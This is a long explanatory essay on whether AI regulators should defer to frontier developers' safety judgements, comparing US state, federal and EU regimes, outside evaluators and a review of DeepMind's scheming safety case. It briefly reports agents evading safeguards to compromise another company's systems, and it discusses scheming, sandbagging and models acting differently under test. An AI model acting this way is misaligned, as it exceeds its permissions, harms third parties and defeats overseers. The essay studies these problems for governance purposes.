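# Should AI regulators defer to developers' safety decisions because legislatures can correct mistakes?

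## What does it mean for a regulator to defer to a developer?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test their own models for dangerous abilities before release and decide which results are good enough. A regulator with some power over the release must decide how far to accept the company's judgment. One argument for accepting it is that a legislature can later pass a law to correct a regulator's mistake. This argument matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

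In September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the US Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. A single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

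Imagine that such a board exists, and that it may forbid a release or attach conditions to it. A developer writes to the board about a new model. The developer's published rules commit it to holding back any model that can break into 20 or more of 40 simulated company networks without human help. The new model broke into 14. The developer concludes that the risk of serious cyberattacks is low enough and plans to release the model in 45 days. The board has the test report, access to the model and those 45 days. (The case and its figures are invented.)

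### The decision and the body that reviews it

An oversight body, or regulator, is a public agency, like the imaginary board, with legal power to examine a developer's deployment of an AI model, set conditions on it or stop it. Some real bodies that test models have much less power. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

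A safety decision is a developer's judgement that a model's risks are low enough to train it further, use it internally or release it. Such a judgement has two parts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe risk evaluation as comparing the results of an analysis with criteria that the organisation chose beforehand. In the example, 14 networks is the result and 20 is the criterion. A regulator could trust the developer's result and still reject its criterion. Aviation works in roughly this way. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly choose their own criteria. For one developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had asked the public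 or regulators what level of risk is acceptable.

Deference means giving a developer's safety decision weight because the developer made it, beyond the weight its stated reasons justify. Legal scholars developed the idea for courts reviewing government agencies, but it also applies to an agency reviewing a company. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, explains it with a school principal, Jane, whose assistant Bob has drawn up a plan for a chemistry lab. If Jane reads the plan and agrees with all of it, she is not deferring, since she would have decided the same way without Bob. If she reads it and would have done it very differently but accepts it anyway, she shows what Dotan calls disagreement deference. If she accepts it on trust because she has no time to read it or knows nothing about labs, she shows avoidance deference.

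A regulator's approval record is poor evidence of how much it defers, because an agency that approves every model may have examined each one and agreed with the developer.

Dotan also distinguishes deference from obedience, because someone who defers could have decided otherwise. By that standard, federal agencies cannot defer to developers under the June executive order, since it gives them no say over whether a model is released. An agency also does not defer when it approves a model on a superior's instructions, which could plausibly happen. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, a nominally independent division, had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

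### Five grades of deference

A regulator can lean on a developer's judgement more or less heavily. The five grades below run from the most deference to none.

With *no review*, the board files the report without learning whether the figure of 14 is sound, and the developer releases the model on day 45.

A *procedure check* establishes whether the developer followed its own rules. Developers usually set out these rules in a safety framework, a document stating which risks they test for, at what thresholds they act and what they then do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that laws and voluntary codes are converging on a duty to write and publish one. The board would confirm that the developer ran all 40 networks, tested the version it is about to release and obtained whatever internal sign-off its framework calls for. It would object if the developer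 had skipped ten networks, but it would not judge whether 20 is a sensible cutoff. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "validator" that could do part of this work. Government bodies would use it to examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Checking a safety case for completeness and consistency is a procedure check. The validator would also assess whether the developer's controls remain effective, which goes beyond a procedure check.

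With a *reasonableness check*, the board looks at the conclusion itself, but only to see whether a competent person could have reached it on the evidence. Suppose the board's engineers would have set the cutoff at 10, which the model fails. They still let the model through because they think informed people could defend a cutoff of 20. They would have rejected a cutoff of 38.

*Weight for reasons* means that the regulator gives the developer's decision as much weight as the reasoning behind it deserves. It follows *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 US Supreme Court case about how much weight a court should give an administrator's opinion. That depends on how thoroughly the administrator considered the matter, whether the reasoning is valid and whether it is consistent with the administrator's earlier and later statements (text on FindLaw). Applying this test, the imaginary board finds that the developer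 gave the model only two hours on each network. With more time, the model might have broken into more of them. Ziosi and colleagues list this problem, under-elicitation, among the uncertainties for which developers should leave a safety margin under the EU's code of practice, and they find that developers often leave none. So the board gives the result less weight and asks for longer runs. If the developer had allowed a week per network and outside testers had repeated the work, the board would have given the same 14 far more weight.

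In a *fresh decision* the board runs its own tests, picks its own cutoff and decides as if nobody had decided before, though it can still use the developer's data. For example, the board might give the model a full day on each network, find that it breaks into 23, and then forbid the release or allow it only to vetted customers. Reading the developer's conclusion first could influence the board's own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests that reviewers estimate the remaining risk themselves before they look at the developer's estimate. It also recommends asking developers how confident they are in their main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest.

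Strictly, only no review, the procedure check and the reasonableness check are deference as defined above. Weight for reasons is a borderline case, and lawyers disagree about whether it counts. Dotan classes *Skidmore* as disagreement deference. *Against Deferential Skidmore* (McGinnis and Pillari 2026) distinguishes two versions. In the "educational" version, a court treats the agency's view as useful information. In the "deferential" version, the court gives that view extra weight because of the agency's expertise, which McGinnis and Pillari argue is unlawful when American courts interpret statutes. The distinction also applies to safety regulators, though the legal argument does not. If the board were evenly divided after the longer runs and approved the model because the developer is the expert, it would be deferring. Weight for reasons, treated as a separate grade, means the educational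 version.

### Wrongful permission and wrongful block

A regulator can err in two ways. It can allow a deployment that it should have stopped or restricted (a wrongful permission), or stop or restrict one that it should have allowed (a wrongful block). Whether a decision was wrongful depends on the risk at the time, not on what happened afterward, so a permission can be wrongful even if the deployment does no harm.

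A wrongful permission mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. If the model in the example can in fact break into real networks, the victims are the firms and hospitals that run them, along with their customers and patients. The developer may also face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* cites reports of a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got around safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models.

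A wrongful block costs the developer revenue and denies would-be users the model's benefits. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even the voluntary 30-day review could delay new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models but don't build them. Wrongly blocking a model with hacking skills would also keep it from people who defend computer systems. The June executive order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Either error could hurt the same rural hospital, since attackers could use a wrongly permitted model against it, and a wrongful block could leave it without the model's help.

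Developers bring regulators the models they want to release, so a regulator that defers to their judgement will sometimes permit a model it should have blocked but will hardly ever wrongly block one. A regulator that makes its own decision can make either mistake.

### Who can correct a mistake

If the board approves the model and it turns out to be dangerous, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can act first. It can withdraw the model, restrict who may use it or add safeguards without anyone's permission. A developer that has published the model's parameters for download (open weights) can't do this, because it cannot recall them.

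Next, the regulator can reopen its decision, impose conditions or order a withdrawal, as far as its statute allows. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. CSIS found little support for shutdown duties in recent state bills. Governments can sometimes use powers made for other purposes. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

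Courts can overturn a regulator's decision that broke the law, and they can make a company pay for harm it caused. But they have to wait for somebody to sue, and they decide only the dispute in front of them.

The legislature has the widest powers. A legislative correction is a statute that reverses a regulator's decision or changes the rule behind it. Congress could ban the model in the example, lower the cutoff for all later models, give the board stronger powers or give its job to someone else. It could also correct a wrongful block by ordering the release to proceed or by removing the board's power to block releases.

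People use the word "reversible" for both the regulator's decision and the deployment. Suppose Congress bans the model a year after the board approved it. The approval is void from that day, so the decision was reversible. The deployment was reversible only if the developer could withdraw or restrict the model before most of the possible harm was done, which depends on what happened during the year and how the developer released the model. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, but that won't recover data that intruders have already stolen. If the developer published the weights, copies sit on private computers all over the world, and a statute can punish people for using them but can't delete them.

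### The argument in premises

A loose version of the argument is already in circulation. On the day of Warner's attempt, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the president and technology executives had signed. According to Roll Call, it made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and added that it might make sense "over time" to turn the listed steps into law. Companies decide now, and legislation can follow. The full argument, which has older relatives in the law on how courts treat other bodies' decisions, goes like this:

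1. Developers know more about the risks of their models than regulators do.
2. Regulators will make mistakes.
3. Legislatures can correct regulators' mistakes.
4. Where one party knows most and a legislature can correct mistakes, the regulator should accept the judgement of the party that knows most.
5. So regulators should defer to developers' safety decisions.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual, so evidence could support or undermine each of them. Premise 4, which usually goes unstated, is about what ought to be done. The conclusion is too, so it does not follow without premise 4. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth, for instance because they think people exposed to a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable, however little they know about the model.

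Premises 1 and 3 are too ambiguous to test as written. "Know more" in premise 1 might cover only what the model can do (the 14 networks) or also how much danger is tolerable (the cutoff of 20). "Can" in premise 3 might mean that a legislature has the legal authority to correct a mistake, or that it would in practice do so soon enough to help. "Defer" in the conclusion is also ambiguous, and could mean anything from filing the developer's report unread to checking that its decisions are reasonable. A reasonableness check is a much weaker form of deference, in which the board only has to tolerate a cutoff it would not have chosen.

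## How much do AI laws leave to the developer's judgement?

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 14 of 40 networks is a large company covered by California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The company must publish its safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on the new model by the day of release. No state official has to approve the cutoff of 20, repeat the test or agree to the release. The company would also have complied if its framework had set the cutoff at 38.

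New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, closely resembles California's law and applies from January 2027. Illinois SB 315 adds compulsory outside audits. The governor had not yet signed it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared it with the other two, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill already lists it among state statutes. The EU supplements its AI Act with a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet the Act's duties.

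The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred to two House committees. Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. The executive branch has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements with developers.

| Regime | Who sets the risk threshold | Who judges whether a model meets it | Who may stop a release on safety grounds | Largest penalty |
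|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Nobody | $3 million per repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, with an outside audit | Nobody | $3 million per repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, who must justify it | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office may do its own evaluation | European Commission, after release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
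| June 2026 order and federal testing agreements | Developer | Developer; government may test | Nobody | None by statute |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer, with an outside auditor | Nobody | None by statute |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress in outline, developers and licensed verifiers in detail | Licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | $10 million per violation per day |
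| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | Federal government | Not public |

### Who sets the threshold

A risk threshold specifies how bad a harm has to be before it counts and how likely it may be before the developer must act. CSIS found that the current American state bills treat a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the three state laws sets a tolerable probability, so that judgement is left to developers. The cutoff of 20 networks is the developer's own view of when a disaster becomes too likely.

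Developers can also change their frameworks. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change, which is close to what the state laws require. If the model had broken into 23 networks, the developer could raise its cutoff to 25, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later, although its report on the model would still be due at release.

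European law requires developers to justify their decisions more fully than the American laws do. CSIS describes the AI Act's four duties for the most powerful models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. The Code supplies that detail, and a company that signs it must describe and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable. An official who thinks 20 is too high can then at least examine the company's argument. The Code also covers more kinds of risk than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

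The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further and sets a statutory standard of acceptable risk. Under the Act, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose an assessor multiplies probability by magnitude, which the test's wording suggests but does not require. A hypothetical model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass. It would still pass if the developer refused to add a $100 million safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster. The test compares total benefits with total risk, so it doesn't require a precaution that is well worth its price if the model would pass without it. It also allows a more useful model to be more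 dangerous.

The test also leaves out many smaller harms. A harm is catastrophic under the bill only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten thousand unconnected break-ins costing $500,000 each would do $5 billion of damage, but none of it would count. The bill sets no minimum size for benefits.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess developers' risk management. They would propose their own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, which the Under Secretary could grant only after finding every element of their plans adequate. The developer, not Congress, would still set the number of networks at 20 in its framework, but a verifier could test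 that number against a standard that the developer had not written.

All of this matters only for models that a law covers. The three state laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can add smaller models it considers dangerous. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as of May 2026.

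The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could amend the law to cover them.

### Who judges whether a model meets it

CSIS reports that the laws in California and New York let developers decide whether to use outside evaluation and only require them to disclose whether they used any. Illinois requires large developers to undergo outside audits, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state has no system for licensing or overseeing the auditors.

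The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier. An earlier draft, from June 2026, required verifiers for all large developers.

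The auditor would defer to the developer more than the verifier would. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, which is a procedure check. The verifier assesses whether the framework and the developer's precautions are adequate, so it could decide that a cutoff of 20 is too high. The bill does not require verifiers to run their own tests. Their work could be a reasonableness check, a fresh decision or something in between, depending on the methods that the Under Secretary approves.

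Both upper tiers depend on revenue, so a laboratory could spend $10 billion training models before it sold anything and still be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

A verifier would also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer hires it. The bill addresses this mainly through licensing. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of any verifier that approved models whose precautions turned out to be inadequate. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

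A regulator that accepts verifiers' reports without reading them defers to the verifiers, and to developers only as far as the verifiers did. If the verifiers deferred heavily to a developer, its judgement could pass both reviews without anyone examining it closely.

The EU's Code also requires outside evaluation, but according to CSIS, a company can skip it when the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or when the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry representatives objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The first exception still allows some of this, because the developer will usually be the one arguing that its new model is similar to an old one.

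CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test some of their models before release. If CAISI spent the 30 days allowed under the June executive order testing the model in the example and found that it could break into 23 networks, CAISI could tell the developer, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

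The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, adds auditors whom the companies hire themselves.

### Who may stop a release

In California, New York and Illinois, no official can stop a release just because a model is too dangerous. Developers must report on a new model before or at release, so officials might first read the report when customers are already using the model. The federal testing arrangements give officials more time but no veto.

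The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission does not approve releases in advance, so the developer decides whether to release a model, and the Commission can step in later if it finds a serious problem. That may be soon enough for a model on the developer's servers, but not for one with published weights, which others may already have copied.

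The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. Trahan's office says this would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

Many worrying models would fall short of that standard. Suppose the verifier concludes that the model's score of 14 is too high because the cutoff should have been 10, but sees no sign of an impending attack. The verifier recommends a fix, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether it considers that enough, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

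The bill lists penalties for refusing access, failing to file reports and misleading officials, but none specifically for rejecting a recommended fix. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and how much discretion developers keep would depend largely on those rules. Trahan announced a summary of an updated version on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

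Negotiators on the Senate draft want to give the government the more direct power to block the release of certain models judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how far the power would reach or who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the three senators leading the talks, said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

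Who runs the tests matters as much as the power to block the model. If developers run them, officials will have to decide whether to block the model based on the company's figure of 14, when government experts may have produced a figure of 23.

The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Legislatures often use such duties when they cannot list every precaution in advance. Courts then decide, usually after something has gone wrong, whether a company was careful enough. A duty of care could move the final decision about the threshold from the developer to a judge. How far it did so would depend on the wording, since a company can aim to prevent a disaster and still do too little.

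### What the penalties punish

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. These are small sums for the companies concerned. The main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

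The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, so a company that refused its verifier access for 100 days could owe $100 million. The penalties for defying an emergency order would be ten times as high, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The state laws punish a developer for hiding its framework, breaking it, failing to report an incident or making false statements about risk. They don't punish it for setting a lax threshold, so a more cautious framework gives a developer more ways to violate it. For example, a company that adopts a cutoff of 10 can be fined for releasing a model that scores 14, while a company with a cutoff of 20 can release the same model without breaking its framework.

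Lawyers have noticed a similar problem with promises made outside the statutes. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice for a company, but for the public it means that penalties tied to a developer's own promises can discourage the developer from promising much.

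Penalties work only if someone finds the breach, and a company's own staff are the people most likely to know about one. CSIS found that the California and Illinois measures protect employees who report wrongdoing, but New York's final law does not. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI criticises the July version of the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

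### Deference by choice and deference by default

On the five-grade scale, California and New York provide no review before release and a procedure check afterwards if the state attorney general investigates. Illinois adds a procedure check by an auditor. The EU normally applies a reasonableness check at most, since companies must justify their thresholds. However, the Commission has the legal power to make a fresh decision about a model on the market. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a procedure check and very large ones at least a reasonableness check. The Senate draft could lead to fresh decisions before release if government experts ran the tests.

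The federal testing agreements and the Accord don't belong on the scale, because they give officials no decision to make.

A regulator may review much less than the law allows for lack of staff. In California, a hundred more engineers would change little. The attorney general could catch more companies breaking their own frameworks but still could not reject a cutoff of 20, because the legislature gave no official that power. Legislators chose this limit, having considered compulsory outside evaluation and left it out of the final law. In Brussels, the same engineers could test more models and question more thresholds. If the AI Office accepts a developer's figure because nobody has time to check it, it shows what Dotan calls avoidance deference, which can happen even if no legislator wanted it.

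The FRONTIER Act could easily produce deference of this second kind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions section. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and what counts as a substantial change to a model. It would then have to license verifiers, review every incident report from developers and keep its rules up to date. It could charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. It could also order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, but its staff would first need to read the verifier's report closely enough to doubt it.

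A regulator needs access to models and the power to act on what it finds, as well as staff. CAISI can test a model before release but cannot block its release. California's attorney general can sue a developer but has no right under SB 53 to test its model, and so relies on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. If the developer in the example had given its model only two hours on each network, CAISI might discover this during its own tests. The attorney general might never hear of it, and would have no violation to pursue if the framework did not specify a longer run.

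The kind of deference also determines who could end it. A larger budget might be enough if an agency defers because it lacks staff, but only new legislation can help if a statute gives the agency no power to reject a threshold. The argument that regulators should defer because legislatures can correct mistakes applies only if the regulator has a choice. The European Commission has that choice, and the Secretary of Commerce would have it under the FRONTIER Act, as would whoever received the blocking power in the Senate draft. In California, the legislature has already made most of the choice.

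## Do developers judge safety better than regulators can?

Where a regulator does have a choice, its best reason to accept a developer's judgement is the argument's first premise, that developers know more about their models' risks than regulators do. On most factual questions about those risks, developers do know much more.

### What developers know

The developer in the example trained the model, so its staff have the weights, the training records, earlier versions of the model (checkpoints) and test results that they left out of the report. They can ask the engineer who built the 40 simulated networks whether the two-hour limit held the model back, and they can rerun the test over a weekend with a longer limit. The board has only the report and the finished model, and 45 days to review them.

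Developers can also act faster. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. To get the same result, an agency would have to learn of the problem and then write an order that could survive a court challenge.

More time with the finished model would not close the gap. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model that staff are running. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concludes that useful testing has to happen inside the company,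 where, for now, most of the people are the developer's own staff.

### How far outsiders have caught up

Outside evaluators gained much more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning text. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding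 of its systems and the company's own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

Access to the private report still made a difference. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, but an official who relied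 on it would have been more confident in it than Anthropic's researchers were.

Outside review can also lead a developer to revise its account of the risks. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

OpenAI started a narrower scheme on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

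Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the conditions. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but a regulator deciding on a release may need the finding before the fix is ready.

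Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its openness about those ties and about redactions counts in its favour, but Gyges is right about authority, since these evaluators have access because developers grant it and they cannot stop a release.

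Even so, a few outsiders learned a good deal within weeks of being let in, so the gap in knowledge between developers and regulators depends partly on access. A legislature could require developers to admit government examiners on terms at least as good as METR's. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Until examiners have that access, a regulator's lack of knowledge is a weak reason for it to defer to a developer that keeps it out.

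### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A developer can know its model well and still make an unsound argument that it is safe. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed tests of these abilities.

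*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They listed objections separately before comparing them, worked out their own account of how the model could do harm, and built three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

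They had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools attached to it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees.

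The reviewers also rejected DeepMind's reasoning about stealth. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one such case is enough to refute the assumption.

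They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

This is weaker evidence against DeepMind's judgement than it may seem. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, yet they judged it by the standard of a release decision. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter an author's bias but tends to produce a long list of faults. DeepMind may have done some of the missing analysis internally.

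The review is better evidence of what outsiders can do. With a public document and about four person-months of work, the reviewers found real problems in a developer's reasoning. Three people working full-time could do that much work within the board's 45 days, but it would cover only one round of comments on one kind of risk.

Other safety engineers doubt that these documents reliably show understanding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace start building a safety case when design begins, whereas the AI safety cases they surveyed mostly justify a model after its developers have built it. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic rubber stamp. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety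 Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce a coherent safety case that no human decision-maker understands. If that happened, a regulator that deferred to the safety case would not be relying on anyone's understanding of it.

### Why a well-informed developer may take too much risk

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer in the example understands its model perfectly. It knows that releasing the model carries a 5 percent chance of a cyber disaster costing $200 billion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The release would earn the developer $2 billion and be worth $3 billion to its users. The developer should hold the model back, because the expected harm exceeds the combined benefit of $5 billion. But the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Its own expected loss is therefore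 $1 billion, so it gains by releasing. If the board defers, it will allow a harmful release even though the developer estimated the risk accurately.

Courts also cannot make a developer pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, even the strictest court cannot recover the other $150 billion, so the company has little financial reason to consider that part of the harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name.

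Competition can push even an unselfish developer toward release. Suppose two developers have similar models, and each could wait three months to add safeguards at a cost of $2 billion. If both wait, the chance of the $200 billion disaster falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, which prevents $8 billion of expected harm at a total cost of $4 billion. If only one waits, the chance falls only to 4.5 percent because its rival's model is still on the market, so waiting prevents $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. A developer that expected its rival to release would therefore release too, even if it cared about every victim as much as about its own profits. Two such developers would support a rule that made them both wait, but if each expected the other to release and the regulator deferred to them separately, both would release early.

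Regulators also have motives, which could make them too cautious. The head of an agency that permits a disaster will face hearings, while people who would have benefited from a blocked model seldom find out what they missed. A legislature could respond by requiring the regulator to count the benefits lost through delay, without handing the decision to the developer.

### Safety frameworks under competition

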